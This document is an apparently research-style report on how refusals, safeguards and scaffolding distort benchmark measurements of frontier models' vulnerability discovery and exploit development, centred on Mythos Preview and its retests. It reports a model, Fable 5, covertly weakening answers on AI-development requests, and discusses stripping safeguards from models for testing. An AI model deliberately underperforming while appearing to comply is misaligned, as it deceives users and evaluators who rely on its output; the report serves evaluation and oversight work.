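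A developer can also test a "helpful-only" version, a copy of the model without the usual training to refuse. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) gives results from such a version for biology tests in areas where OpenAI trains its models to refuse. But a helpful-only version is a separate model and may also differ in ability. Astra's helpful-only version scored 0.35 to Astra's 0.40 on a protein-function test, and 0.45 to Astra's 0.42 on a test about how viruses enter cells. These differences are small and could be noise. For the protein test, OpenAI reports the higher figure, which is sensible when the aim is to avoid underestimating a danger.

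Outsiders mostly have to rely on trusted access, in which a developer loosens the safeguards for users it has vetted. These programmes have tiers, and the tier used in Kassianik and colleagues' test, for instance, did not give access to OpenAI's specialised cyber model. A refusal under trusted access may therefore mean only that the tester needs a higher tier.

An open-weight model is easier to test because, as the AI Security Institute notes, users can remove its safeguards. If an open-weight baseline model refuses a task, the evaluator should remove the safeguards and try again, since an attacker could do the same.

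Government evaluators now use some of these methods. For its comparison with Kimi K3, CAISI disabled the system-level safeguards of closed American models "to reduce refusals", though some refusals may have remained. The most capable of those models ran their own code for 20 of the 41 ExploitBench flaws on average, compared with none for Kimi K3. This is good evidence that the American models are more capable. But an ordinary customer might not get more exploits from them than from Kimi K3, because their public versions have the safeguards on. In its assessment of the open-weight GLM-5.2, CAISI reports ability and safeguards separately. It found that the model's cyber ability is similar to that of Opus 4.6 and that its safeguards allow help with exploit development.

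### Scoring the refusals that remain

Benchmarks have no common rule for scoring the remaining refusals. *PentestEval* (2025), which tests models on the stages of a simulated break-in, reruns refused tasks and doesn't count the refusals as failures. It recorded only 6 refusals in 648 runs of the stages where models write exploits, so almost any rule would have given the same scores. Rerunning wouldn't have helped with Fable 5, which refused every time. With a model that refuses about half the time, rerunning would measure what a persistent user gets, which may well be the right measure for an attacker.

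*BioSecBench-Refusal* (2026), a biosecurity benchmark, has a more informative scheme. It reports three shares of the same total: runs the model refused, runs the provider blocked, and runs that went ahead. Separating refusals from blocks matters because switching off a classifier removes only the blocks. However, the benchmark's pass rates leave out refused runs, so on their own they could make a model look better than it should, as model B's 70% does.

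OpenAI sometimes reports a score both with and without an adjustment for refusals. On a test of troubleshooting laboratory procedures, Astra scored 48.44%, or 63.46% "refusal-adjusted". If the adjustment simply drops the refused questions, Astra refused about 24% of them, and its true rate lies between roughly 48%, if it would have got them all wrong, and 72%, if it would have got them all right. OpenAI's warning line for this test is 36.4%, the score of a strong human expert. The whole range is above that line, so the uncertainty doesn't affect the decision, though it would if the line were at 60%.

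Other reports don't give enough information to tell a refusal from an inability. The AI Security Institute's post on Mythos Preview, the source of the cyber-range results, doesn't mention refusals or say whether any safeguards were active. Cheng and colleagues don't discuss refusals by the rival models on ExploitBench either. *ExploitBench* (2026) concludes that publicly deployed models "cannot reliably produce" what an attacker needs to escape the browser engine's protected memory area, but the word "cannot" is justified only if the models tried.

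Some evidence suggests that Mythos Preview's rivals did try. Every model triggered the flaws, so none refused the whole task at the outset, and the rivals fell short even in a variant of the test that prompted models to continue if they stopped too early. But a model could still have refused the more dangerous later steps, and only a published refusal count would rule that out.

To avoid these problems, a results table would put each run into one of five categories: solved, tried and failed, refused by the model, blocked by a classifier, and lost to a technical fault. Faults need their own category because they can also look like failures. Kassianik and colleagues counted six connection and software errors against MiniMax M3, an open-weight Chinese model, which was fair because they were measuring the service as its users experience it. An evaluator measuring what the model can do would exclude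 or repeat those six runs.

### Handovers and hidden limits

Testing a model as sold brings two further problems, and Fable 5 had both. Because Opus 4.8 answers the requests that Fable 5's cyber classifiers block, the score of "Fable 5" becomes a blend of two models:

score = P(allowed) × Fable 5's success rate + P(handed over) × Opus 4.8's success rate

In Kassianik and colleagues' test, no other model took over blocked runs, and Fable 5 scored 0% on Cybench while Opus 4.8 scored 76.2%. If every blocked run had gone to Opus 4.8 instead, the score recorded for Fable 5 would have been about 76%, with the same safeguards. A tester who didn't notice the handover would conclude that Fable 5 is no better than Opus 4.8, and might cite this as proof that Mythos-class models are not unusually capable. The handover is easy to miss in an automated test, because the program may save only the text of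 each answer and discard Anthropic's notice.

Fable 5's hidden limits were harder to detect because the model still replied and the user got no notice. Goldman (2026) reports in *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5* that, according to its system card, the model would deliberately weaken its answers to requests about developing frontier AI. After researchers protested, Anthropic apologised and told Goldman, the day after the release, that it would make these limits visible.

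The limits did not apply to cybersecurity, where Fable 5's blocks were visible from the start. Anthropic estimated that the limits would affect about 0.03% of traffic, but a benchmark on AI development might consist almost entirely of affected requests. While the policy lasted, a tester could have watched Fable 5 accept a task and do it badly, with no way to know that the model could do better. Counting refusals doesn't reveal this kind of limit, because the model doesn't refuse. An outsider can discover it only if the developer discloses it or provides an unrestricted version for comparison.

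### GPT-6 Astra, as rated and as sold

OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026, has an unusually large gap between what it can do and what most customers can get from it. *Path to Astra* (OpenAI, 2026) rates its cyber capability "Critical", a rating OpenAI had never given a model before. A model qualifies if it can find and exploit unknown flaws of all severity levels in many well-defended critical systems without human help, or if it can plan and carry out new kinds of attack on hardened targets given only a general goal. In one of OpenAI's tests, Astra found unknown flaws in a hardened browser and, after 41 hours in total, had a working exploit chain against the official release.

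The public version refuses even to write a proof-of-concept exploit, according to eWeek's *GPT-6 Astra*. OpenAI's system card gives completion rates for the default version and for Daybreak Blue, its access programme for vetted defenders.

| Task | GPT-5.6 Sol, default | Astra, default | GPT-5.6 Sol, Daybreak Blue | Astra, Daybreak Blue |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Writing proof-of-concept exploits | 5% | 2.4% | 90% | 92% |
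| Simulated attacks for defensive testing | 8% | 7.4% | 66% | 76.9% |

Astra's default version looks slightly worse than its predecessor at both tasks. With Daybreak Blue, Astra is slightly better at writing proof-of-concept exploits and clearly better at simulated attacks. The default figures reflect stricter safeguards. OpenAI reports that Astra refuses 91.5% of the requests in its cyber jailbreak tests, compared with 59% for Sol.

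The default figures are the relevant ones for a company choosing a tool for its programmers, while the Daybreak Blue figures are more relevant to someone worried about a bypass. Even the Daybreak Blue figures understate what the underlying model can do, because the programme keeps some blocks in place. On a separate set of advanced cyber requests, Astra fully completed only 3.5% with Daybreak Blue, but that figure, like the 2.4%, is not a measure of ability.

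News coverage can easily lead readers to confuse what a model can do with what its public version will do. Android Central's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Astra with hacking risks in check* reports Astra's perfect score on ExploitBench and correctly explains that the public version won't write exploits. A reader who remembers only the 100% would attribute it to the public version, but OpenAI obtained its published Astra results with Daybreak Blue access, which most customers can't buy. OpenAI also applies stricter refusals to accounts it considers high-risk, so two outside testers could get different scores from the same model on the same day. If a tester with an ordinary account reports that Astra fails at exploit development, that is not evidence either way about whether the Critical rating is right.

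### Did Mythos Preview only seem better because it refused less?

Refusals can make a model look weaker than it is, but they can also make a newer model look like a bigger advance than it is, if the older models its users had tried refused the same tasks. Insurance Journal's *Fears of Unfettered Hacking Spurred by Anthropic’s Mythos AI Model Overstated* (2026), a news report from May, suggests that this may have happened with Mythos Preview. It states that the model has fewer guardrails than earlier ones and so allows activities that they would not. The statement follows remarks by Anthony Grieco, Cisco's chief security officer, but it isn't in quotation marks, so it may be the reporter's paraphrase. It is still plausible, because Anthropic gave Mythos Preview only to selected partners and so had less need for refusals.

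Much of what early users praised has little to do with refusals. Grieco spoke of faster scanning and fewer false alarms, and refusing less doesn't make a model better at telling real flaws from imaginary ones. Another early user, an experienced vulnerability researcher, said that Mythos Preview finds more "with a weaker prompt" than its predecessors did. This is more ambiguous, since older models may have needed long prompts because they understood less or because the user had to persuade them that the work was legitimate. But the same researcher said that AI had been finding more bugs than they could handle "for months if not years", so refusals can't have done much to keep this user from finding bugs.

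Refusals explain very little of the gap between Opus 4.6 and Mythos Preview in exploit development. On ExploitGym, Opus 4.6 succeeded 15 times and Mythos Preview succeeded 157 times, a ratio of about 10.5. If ability stays the same, removing all refusals can multiply a score by at most 1 ÷ P(allowed), where P(allowed) is the share of tasks the older model does not refuse. This assumes that the older model refuses easy and hard tasks alike. For refusals alone to explain the gap, Opus 4.6 would have had to refuse more than 90% of the tasks. But it ran with the filters off and averaged 286 calls per task, almost as many as Mythos Preview's 289. A model that refused nine tasks in ten would have made far fewer. Prompting may have played a small part. Wang and colleagues say that Mythos Preview had an additional instruction file, but Cheng and colleagues describe the prompts as identical.

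Someone who tried the ExploitGym tasks on GPT-5.5 with its default filters would have got no working exploits, while the same person with access to Mythos Preview would have got about 157. With its filters off, GPT-5.5 produces 120. Roughly three quarters of the apparent improvement between the products as sold would therefore come from a difference in what they allow, and only a quarter from greater ability.

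## If other models find the same bug, is the capability no longer special?

Refusals account for little of Mythos Preview's lead in exploit development. Its lead in vulnerability discovery is harder to judge, because Anthropic's announcement in April relied mostly on real flaws the model had found rather than on a test also run on rival models. In the following weeks, security companies and academics tested whether older or cheaper models could find some of the same flaws. Some reported that even tiny models could, while others reported that leading models could not. Their results differ mainly because they gave the models very different amounts of help.

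### What Anthropic claimed, and how it searched

In April Carlini and colleagues wrote that Mythos Preview could find and exploit zero-days in every major operating system and every major web browser when a user told it to. The few patched flaws they described in detail included the FreeBSD flaw, a 27-year-old one in OpenBSD, an operating system known mainly for its security, and a 16-year-old one in FFmpeg, a widely used video library. They also reported thousands of other flaws they believed were of high or critical severity. Expert contractors had reviewed 198 of the model's reports by hand and agreed exactly with its severity rating in 89% of them.

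The search method was fairly simple. The team put a program and its source code in an isolated container and gave the model a prompt of about a paragraph asking it to find a vulnerability. The model first ranked the program's files from 1 to 5 by how likely they were to contain interesting bugs. Many copies worked in parallel, each on a different file, starting with the highest ranked. Each copy read the code, ran the program to test possible bugs, and produced either a bug report with a proof-of-concept or a statement that it had found none. Another copy read the reports and filtered out bugs that were real but unimportant.

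The team made about a thousand runs on OpenBSD for under $20,000 in total, and found the 27-year-old flaw along with several dozen other findings. The run that found the flaw cost under $50, but Carlini and colleagues warn that this figure makes sense only with hindsight, because nobody could have known beforehand which run would succeed. A tester who already knows which file contains the flaw can repeat the $50 run and skip the rest.

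Most of the retests used the FreeBSD and OpenBSD flaws, and the OpenBSD flaw is harder to spot. The FreeBSD code copies data from the network into a fixed space in memory without checking that the data fit. This is a textbook error, and Carlini and colleagues call the flaw relatively straightforward. The OpenBSD code omits a check that looks unnecessary. The omission does harm only because comparisons between very distant numbers give the wrong answer, which allows two seemingly incompatible conditions to both hold. To find the flaw, a reader has to notice the missing check and the faulty comparison, and see how they combine.

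### Small models on isolated code

The most widely quoted retest came from Stanislav Fort, founder of AISLE, which sells an AI system for finding and fixing vulnerabilities. In *AI Cybersecurity After Mythos*, he describes cutting the vulnerable function out of each program and sending it to eight small or cheap models in a single request, without tools. All eight found the FreeBSD flaw. The smallest, OpenAI's open-weight GPT-OSS-20b, has only 3.6 billion active parameters (those it uses on any one piece of text).

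The models' results differed on the OpenBSD flaw. GPT-OSS-120b, with 5.1 billion active parameters, recovered the core of the flaw and proposed essentially the same fix that OpenBSD had adopted. Kimi K2, an earlier relative of Kimi K2.7, recovered part of it. The other six failed, including Qwen3 32B, which described the code as robust even though it had analysed the FreeBSD flaw well. Fort concluded that the competitive advantage in AI security lies in the system around the model, and that the ability to find flaws is already widely available.

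He acknowledged that the models' scores are an upper bound on what they would achieve in an unaided search, because he had supplied the right function and often a hint. When he asked the models how an attacker might exploit the FreeBSD flaw, they gave plausible answers, but none of them built anything. He also wrote that Mythos Preview is almost certainly very capable, and that he objected only to the suggestion that nobody else had such abilities.

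A model that labels all code vulnerable would also have scored eight out of eight, so the test needs a negative control, an item with no flaw in it. Fort had included one from the start, a short practice program from the software-security organisation OWASP that looks open to a database attack but isn't. GPT-OSS-20b, DeepSeek R1 and Kimi K2 correctly classified it as safe, while Claude Sonnet 4.5 and most of the GPT-5.4 models he tried did not. This is weaker evidence for small models than it seems, because Fort says the program is almost certainly in the training data of large models, and he first ran the test in May 2025. Claude Opus 4.6 passes it.

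Chase Brower, a reader, ran a better control by giving GPT-OSS-20b the repaired version of the FreeBSD function. The model still reported a vulnerability. Fort then ran the repaired function through six models, three times each, and published the results on 9 April. The models correctly called it safe in only 6 of the 18 runs. GPT-OSS-20b, Kimi K2 and DeepSeek R1 were wrong every time and gave false reasons why the repair didn't work.

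For GPT-OSS-20b, the chance of an alarm was the same whether or not the function had a flaw:

P(alarm | flawed) ÷ P(alarm | repaired) = (3/3) ÷ (3/3) = 1

With a ratio of 1, the alarm alone gives no reason to believe that a function is flawed. GPT-OSS-20b also explained the flaw correctly in the flawed version, but it gave an equally confident, false explanation for the repaired version, so someone who didn't already know the answer would have had to check both. GPT-OSS-120b was right in all six runs, three on each version, which is some evidence that it can tell them apart.

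### Models given the whole file

Other testers told the model which file to examine but not where in it to look. Vidoc Security's *We Reproduced Anthropic's Mythos Findings With Public Models* describes tests of GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6 on five patched examples from Anthropic's materials, using an open-source coding agent. The model first planned how to divide the file into chunks. Separate agents then examined one chunk each and could also consult other files.

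Both models found the FreeBSD flaw in all three runs, and both found a certificate-checking flaw in Botan, a cryptography library. Only Opus 4.6 found the OpenBSD flaw, in all three runs. Neither model fully found the FFmpeg flaw or a flaw in wolfSSL, another cryptography library. In the best wolfSSL run, the model identified a missing check in the right place but was wrong about what its absence would allow. The models found the flaw in five of the ten model-flaw pairings, so the post's title overstates the results. Vidoc also did not try to reproduce the exploits.

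The OpenBSD result is still important. Anyone could buy access to Opus 4.6, and when given only the file, it apparently found the subtlest flaw Anthropic has published three times out of three. If others can repeat this, Mythos Preview is not the only model that can find that flaw once pointed at the file.

Semgrep, which sells code-scanning tools, reports an apparently opposite result in *Needles and haystacks* (2026). It gave five models the whole file and asked them to find the vulnerability, running each model eight times on each of the two flaws. In 80 runs, no model gave a fully correct account of either flaw, and only three runs named the right function as the main finding. Refusals can't explain this, because only six responses were empty or refusals. In almost all the others, the model attempted the task but reported something else.

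Semgrep then gave the models just the vulnerable function, and they did much better. Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 identified the FreeBSD flaw and much of its mechanism in every run, although Semgrep's strict scoring didn't count this as fully correct. On OpenBSD, Opus 4.6 was fully correct once and got two of the three elements of the flaw in the other seven runs. Semgrep writes in its summary that no model finds these flaws without "extremely revealing hints", so it must be counting the function as such a hint.

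Opus 4.6 found the OpenBSD flaw in three of three runs for Vidoc and in none of eight whole-file runs for Semgrep. Luck is an unlikely explanation, because if the two set-ups made no difference, the chance that all three successes among the eleven runs would fall to Vidoc is 1 in 165. The planning step is a more likely reason. Vidoc's set-up divided the file first, which turned one hard question about thousands of lines into many easier questions about a few dozen lines each. This is close to what Semgrep did by hand in its second test, but the model made Vidoc's division itself, so Vidoc didn't have to know where the flaw was.

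But this method gives the model many more chances to raise a false alarm. Vidoc's planning step split the FreeBSD file into 42 chunks, and the flaw was in the thirtieth. Vidoc doesn't state in its write-up how many problems the agents reported in the other 41.

David and Gervais (2026), in *Benchmarking Mythos-Linked Bug Rediscovery*, ran the most carefully controlled of these tests, at University College London. They took six flaws linked to Mythos Preview, gave each model the right file and tools for searching it, and withheld the CVE number, the fix and internet access. Three models each made three attempts at each flaw, and only 6 of the 54 attempts succeeded, five of them by GPT-5.5. The other success is in a row labelled Claude Opus 4.7, but the model identifier listed for it is that of Claude Opus 4, from May 2025, so the result is very weak evidence about Opus 4.7.

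The next table puts these tests in order, with the most helpful set-up first.

| What the model received | FreeBSD flaw | OpenBSD flaw |
|---|---|---|
| The function and hints (AISLE) | 8 of 8 models | 1 of 8 models fully, 1 partly |
| The function (Semgrep) | Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 mostly right in 8 of 8 runs each | Opus 4.6 fully right in 1 of 8 runs, GPT-5.4 in none |
| The file, which the model divided into chunks (Vidoc) | Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 in 3 of 3 runs each | Opus 4.6 in 3 of 3 runs, GPT-5.4 in none |
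| The file, with search tools (University College London) | GPT-5.5 in 3 of 3 runs, Kimi K2 in none | No model in 9 runs |
| The file in one piece (Semgrep) | GPT-5.4 mostly right in 2 of 8 runs | Qwen 3.6 Plus mostly right in 1 of 8 runs |

The number of runs is small, so GPT-5.4's failures on OpenBSD don't show that it can't find the flaw. At the usual 95% confidence level, a model that fails three times out of three could still have a true success rate of up to about 63%, and one that fails eight times out of eight could have a rate of up to about 31%. Someone who paid for a hundred runs might well find the flaw.

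Two famous flaws are also a poor sample of all flaws. *HoF-Bench* (Simecek, Babayeva and colleagues, 2026) tested ten small models on 95 flaws that AISLE's own system had discovered, giving them the relevant files, usually a few hundred to a few thousand lines long. The best model, GPT-5.6 Luna, found 65 of the flaws in four passes. The median model found 81% of the flaws in JavaScript code but only 31% of those in C, the language used for most operating systems, including FreeBSD and OpenBSD. So small models given the right file can find most of a large collection of real flaws, but they are weakest on the kind of code that Anthropic chose to showcase. Because AISLE built the benchmark from its own AI's discoveries, it probably favours flaws that AI systems find easy.

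### What a retest gives away

To find an unknown flaw in a real codebase, a searcher has to pick a file and a place in it, then think of the specific way the code there might go wrong. Someone must then confirm the suspicion and decide that it deserves attention before all the others. In AISLE's first test, Fort supplied the place and part of the idea. He also knew the answer, so he could recognize a correct response immediately.

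Isolating the code removes most of the search. According to David and Gervais, the vulnerable OpenBSD function has 179 lines and its file has 4,461, so a model that receives only the function has about one twenty-fifth as much to read. It also has far fewer wrong ideas to pursue. David and Gervais found that models mostly failed by settling early on some other suspicious-looking part of the file. Kimi K2 recognised the FreeBSD flaw easily when Fort gave it the function, but in their test it made 21 suggestions over 18 attempts and none matched the target. (The two tests may have used different versions of Kimi K2, so the comparison is rough.)

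Telling a model which file contains the bug helps it less than telling it which function does. Anthropic's search ranks files before examining them, and it gives the top rank to files that process raw data from the internet, as the OpenBSD file does. Another model using the same method would probably have examined that file early. Naming the file saves the tester from searching the other files and dealing with the false alarms they would have produced, but it gives the model little information about the flaw.

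Hints help the model work out what the flaw is. *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overstated*, an essay by a penetration tester on the Effective Altruism Forum, quotes AISLE's prompt for the OpenBSD flaw. In it, AISLE told the models to consider how the comparisons behave when the numbers wrap round, which is the step that makes the flaw hard to see. The FreeBSD prompt mentioned that the length of the copied data comes from the network. Fort's defence is that a good scaffold would supply similar context. That seems right about the location, as Vidoc's planning step shows, but it is less convincing about the hint. A scaffold could ask about wrapping wherever code compares numbers, but it would then ask the same leading question about a great deal of sound code, and some models would wrongly report a flaw.

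A subtler problem is that a model may have memorised the published answer. Memorisation can't explain the success of the GPT-OSS models, which OpenAI released in August 2025, because the early public work on the FreeBSD flaw dates to March 2026, according to *Two more FreeBSD security fixes out of Anthropic Claude*, a thread on the FreeBSD forum. It is a more serious worry for newer models, and it will get worse as companies train models on text that discusses these flaws.

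Even when the model has no memory of the flaw, the tester knows the answer. Fort used this knowledge to choose which function to cut out and which details to mention. Every prompt in the original test of the two showcase flaws contained something to find, so the test could not penalize a model for flagging safe code. The testers also knew when to stop looking, whereas in an original search a correct report is mixed in with many incorrect ones that look much like it.

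### False alarms in a large codebase

Suppose, with invented figures, that a codebase has 10,000 functions and 5 of them contain a real flaw. Two detectors both catch all five. One also flags 20% of the sound functions, and the other flags only 0.1% of them. The number of false alarms is

false alarms = sound functions × false-alarm rate

which gives 9,995 × 0.2 = 1,999 for the first detector and 9,995 × 0.001, or about 10, for the second.

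| False-alarm rate | Real flaws flagged | False alarms | Share of alarms that are real | Time to check them at 15 minutes each |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 5 | 1,999 | 0.25% | 501 hours |
| 0.1% | 5 | about 10 | 33% | under 4 hours |

If a tester gave these detectors only the five flawed functions, both would get a perfect score. The first would be nearly useless for searching the whole codebase, because a reviewer would expect to read about 400 reports for each real flaw. Either kind of detector could have produced AISLE's original eight-out-of-eight result.

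The models in Fort's later test flagged the repaired function in 12 of 18 runs, or 67%. Applying that rate to a whole codebase would be unfair, because a recently repaired function still looks a lot like a vulnerable one and most code doesn't. But even a far lower rate would produce more false alarms than a reviewer could check.

Running the detector repeatedly finds more flaws but also produces more false alarms. If the first detector's errors were independent from one pass to the next, three passes would flag 49% of the sound functions at least once. Simecek and colleagues found that each model caught roughly 12 to 20 more of the 95 flaws in four passes than in one. On average, the models reported three or four distinct problems for each known flaw they found. Every file in that benchmark contained a known flaw, so the ratio would presumably be higher in a search of a whole codebase. Nobody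 checked whether the extra reports described other real flaws, so they weren't necessarily false.

A second check can remove many of the first detector's false alarms. If it rejected 95% of them and kept all the real flaws, about 100 false alarms would remain. For memory flaws, standard tools can provide this check once the model has an input that triggers the flaw. Mythos Preview used these tools in its search, and Carlini and colleagues reported that they had not yet found a false positive among its FFmpeg findings. A model that is good at writing proofs of concept can also be more useful for discovery, because it can confirm that a flaw is real. The models in AISLE's test could not do this because they could not run code.

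But nobody outside Anthropic knows how many false alarms Mythos Preview raises before these checks, a complaint Bruce Schneier and David Lie make in *Mythos and Cybersecurity*, an essay on Schneier on Security. Anthropic had already sorted the 198 reports that contractors reviewed, so the high agreement on severity is weak evidence about the raw output. Carlini and colleagues also concede they lack a near-perfect check for logic flaws, where the program does the wrong thing without corrupting memory. Critics of AISLE's test are right to ask for a false-alarm rate, but Anthropic hasn't published one for its own model.

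### AISLE's reply

Fort responded to the criticism that the models had been given too much help by scanning a whole codebase. Fort's *System Over Model* describes a simple program that sends each file separately to a cheap model, asks for vulnerabilities, and then has the model review its own findings several times. Using GPT-5.4-nano, OpenAI's smallest model in that series, the program scanned roughly 35,000 files of the FreeBSD kernel, the core of the operating system. Hundreds of findings remained after the model's review. Fort's team then used coding assistants to take a closer look at the 30 to 40 with the highest confidence scores.

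Some of the findings were real. A FreeBSD maintainer confirmed one bug and prepared a fix, and FreeBSD's security team was still investigating a memory flaw that appeared to be about 26 years old. AISLE spent less than $100 on model fees, including a scan of OpenBSD and all the comparison tests but not counting the reviewers' time.

This is much better evidence than the first test, because nobody knew where the new bugs were and so couldn't have given them away. It shows that a very cheap model, with a suitable scaffold and skilled reviewers, can find real unknown bugs in a mature operating system, but not that the same scan would have found the flaws Mythos Preview found. Fort tested six models on the known FreeBSD flaw, but he scored them only on the file that contains it, and reports no rediscovery of the OpenBSD flaw.

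The extra reviews improved the models' judgement of repaired code, but the models caught the flaw less often. Three models took part in both of Fort's FreeBSD tests. In the first, they caught the flaw in 9 of 9 runs and recognised the repair in 5 of 9. In the second, with the new program and the whole file, they caught the flaw in 6 of 9 and recognised the repair in 8 of 9.

Fort argues that scanning a whole directory would give the same result as scanning the one file, because the program treats each file independently. The program would flag the bug either way, but in a directory scan, a reviewer who reads only the top 40 of several hundred findings may never reach it.

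An independent test suggests this problem is real. In *System Over Model, Tested*, the security blogger clearbluejar ran AISLE's program on about 50 FreeBSD files, including the one with the known flaw, using two open-weight models. One run produced 30 findings and the other 21, but neither included the known flaw. Clearbluejar checked all 30 against the source code and found only one real defect.

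Repeated tests on the single file showed that the misses were partly bad luck. Google's Gemma model found the flaw in 17 of 17 further scans, and GPT-OSS-20b kept it in 11 of 14 further reviews. The false alarms were more persistent. The author then added a stage that checks whether an attacker could reach the suspicious code, which cut the 30 findings to 5 and the 21 to 4. In five separate tests on the known flaw, this stage kept it every time. These results support Fort's view that better scaffolding can make up for a weak model. However, the author designed the stage after reading the findings it was tested on, so it may do less well on other code.

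AISLE has since relied more on its record of original discoveries. Fort's *"Mythos" at Home, and It's Called AISLE* cites a University of California, Berkeley project that tracks AI discoveries and ranks AISLE first in three of eight categories. In a forum reply to critics, Fort adds that AISLE has found flaws in codebases that Mythos had already searched, including FreeBSD. The FreeBSD forum thread lists three CVEs that AISLE found in FreeBSD. By July 2026, AISLE had been credited with 287 CVEs across 78 projects, according to Simecek and colleagues.

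These discoveries avoid the problems of hints and published answers, and most of them went through outside maintainers. They show that a company can find serious unknown flaws in heavily reviewed software without Mythos Preview. They are less useful for comparing models, because AISLE's experts built the system and run it with a range of models, which have included Anthropic's. CVE counts also depend on where each company looked, how long it spent and how quickly it could publish, and Anthropic had disclosed only a tiny share of its findings in April. AISLE found something Mythos had missed, but every system probably misses some flaws. In HoF-Bench, one pass from each of four different models found slightly more flaws than four passes of the best model.

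### Is the ability already widespread?

Schneier and Lie wrote that there is "no reason to believe that Mythos Preview is unique", citing AISLE's results. Vidoc concluded that defenders should prepare for attackers who already have these abilities. APNIC's *The day after the zero-days* (2026) similarly concludes that discovery depends on organising the search and doesn't require a frontier model. It describes using Claude Opus 4.7, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and the open-weight GLM-5.1, with a home-made scaffold, to reproduce a kernel flaw that Mythos had found. The other models did succeed, but how much of the result such scaffolding can explain is a separate question.

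The critics reply that the retests changed the task. Semgrep's *Mythos* compares them to the vendors who, after the Heartbleed flaw was announced in 2014, rushed to show that their tools could find it. The Effective Altruism Forum essay points out that people cited AISLE's first test as evidence for much more than AISLE had claimed. Headlines like The Decoder's *The myth of Claude Mythos crumbles* make that easy, although the article itself reports that the small models raised false alarms on repaired code and that Mythos may keep an advantage in building exploits. The essay concludes that AISLE's research should not change anyone's opinion of Mythos's abilities.

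Recognising the FreeBSD flaw clearly doesn't take an exceptional model, though someone who had read only Anthropic's announcement could reasonably have thought it did. Two ordinary commercial models found the flaw reliably when given the file, and much smaller ones recognised it when given the function. AISLE's test also resembles the position of an attacker exploiting an N-day, who can see from the published fix which code was wrong. Mythos Preview would give that attacker little uplift over a free model in understanding a flaw of this kind. The uplift may be greater for writing a working exploit, where AISLE does not claim to match Mythos.

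The critics have the stronger argument on unknown flaws. An attacker looking for a zero-day has no fix to read and no hint about wrapping numbers, and must investigate every false alarm. Nobody appears to have published a blind search of all of OpenBSD in which an older model found the 27-year-old flaw. Vidoc's result with Opus 4.6 makes it plausible that such a search would succeed, since choosing the file is probably the easier part, but the cost and the number of false alarms are unknown. The University College London result is a reason for caution, because GPT-5.5 failed three times to find the flaw even when given the file.

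Most of the testers had something to gain. AISLE, Vidoc and Semgrep all sell security products, and each drew a conclusion that suits what it sells. AISLE and Vidoc found that the system around the model matters most, and Semgrep found that models do better when conventional code analysis first identifies where they should look. The Effective Altruism Forum essay says that Schneier apparently advises AISLE, judging by LinkedIn. These interests are a reason to give extra weight to results that go against them, such as Fort's finding that most of the models he tested raised false alarms on repaired code. They don't make the other results wrong, and AISLE and Semgrep published enough material for others to check theirs.

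None of these outside tests included Mythos Preview, which the testers could not buy. The tests can disprove the claim that only Mythos Preview can find a certain flaw, but they can't measure how much better it is at finding flaws. This limits Semgrep's result as much as AISLE's. The five models failed when they had eight tries at a whole file, but Mythos Preview might also have failed under those conditions. Anthropic reported one success on OpenBSD after about a thousand runs over many files, and it hasn't said how often the model finds the flaw when it looks at the file that contains it.

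## What do head-to-head tests show about Mythos Preview and its rivals?

To measure how much better Mythos Preview is than its rivals, a tester has to give them all the same tasks and score them by the same rules. A shared benchmark does this with dozens or hundreds of tasks, which is enough to compare success rates. Retests of the flaws Anthropic published can't measure the difference, even if they include Mythos Preview, because Anthropic picked those flaws from the model's successes. A rival could at best match Mythos Preview on them, and the results wouldn't show whether GPT-5.5 can find flaws that Mythos Preview misses.

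Most of the direct evidence comes from two academic benchmarks published in May 2026, ExploitBench and ExploitGym. Both start from known, patched flaws and test exploit development, not discovery. Epoch AI wrote in June that no unsaturated benchmark measured how well models find flaws in source code.

### ExploitBench

Lee and Brumley, security researchers at Carnegie Mellon University, built ExploitBench from 41 flaws in V8, the engine that runs JavaScript in Chrome and many other programs. They gave each model the faulty source code, the official fix and ordinary programming tools, and left V8's usual defences on. Each model had three runs at each flaw, with up to 300 turns per run. A turn is one round of thinking plus one use of a tool.

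A program then checked which of the 16 steps the model had completed, without any human or AI judge. To test whether an exploit can read any part of memory, for example, the program hides a random number at a random address and checks whether the exploit retrieves it. It repeats the check three times with fresh numbers, so an address copied from a published exploit fails.

The next table groups the steps into stages and gives the number of flaws out of 41 for each model's best of three runs with the standard scaffold.

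| Model | Triggered the flaw | Gained some control inside the protected memory | Got outside the protected memory | Ran its own code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos Preview | 37 | 35 | 21 | 18 |
| GPT-5.5 | 27 | 13 | 2 | 0 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 24 | 12 | 0 | 0 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 23 | 16 | 0 | 0 |
| Kimi K2.6 | 16 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

All nine models in the test reached the faulty lines of code for at least 38 of the flaws, which isn't surprising because the fix shows where those lines are. They differed more in triggering the flaws, and Claude Haiku 4.5 triggered only 5. The biggest difference was at the edge of the protected memory, where every model except Mythos Preview almost always stopped. If Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 were equally able, the chance that one of them would get all 18 full successes would be about 1 in 130,000.

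Anthropic's figure of 21 is higher than the 18 in the table because it includes a second variant, in which the scaffold reminded models to keep going, and so counts the best of six runs. In that variant, Mythos Preview ran its own code for 16 flaws, including a few for which it had not done so in the first variant. GPT-5.5 did not run its own code for any flaw in either variant of the standard scaffold. It did so for one flaw when it worked through Codex, OpenAI's own coding program, and for a second when it had both Codex and the reminders.

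The count of 21 to 2 is a fair summary of full success, but it understates how close GPT-5.5 came. On the benchmark's website, Lee and Brumley publish a grid of the furthest stage each model reached on each flaw. GPT-5.5 got outside the protected memory on 10 of the 41 flaws with Codex and reminders, while Mythos Preview did so on 29 with reminders alone.

The preprint, *ExploitBench*, states that Anthropic supplied free use of its models but had no involvement in the measurements. Lee and Brumley contradict this on the website, where they say that they have no access to Mythos Preview and that Anthropic ran all the Claude models on its own infrastructure and sent them the results, which they audited and reproduced. Cheng and colleagues give much the same account. A working exploit is hard to fake, because anyone with the right version of V8 can run it. But outsiders have to take Anthropic's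 word for how the model produced it, including how many attempts it made.

### ExploitGym

Wang and colleagues tested a much wider range of software with ExploitGym. Of its 898 flaws, 520 are in ordinary programs, 185 in V8 and 193 in the Linux kernel. The model receives an input that triggers the flaw. It then has two hours and a single attempt to turn this input into an exploit that retrieves a hidden flag. An AI judge reads the record and counts a success only if the model exploited the flaw it was given.

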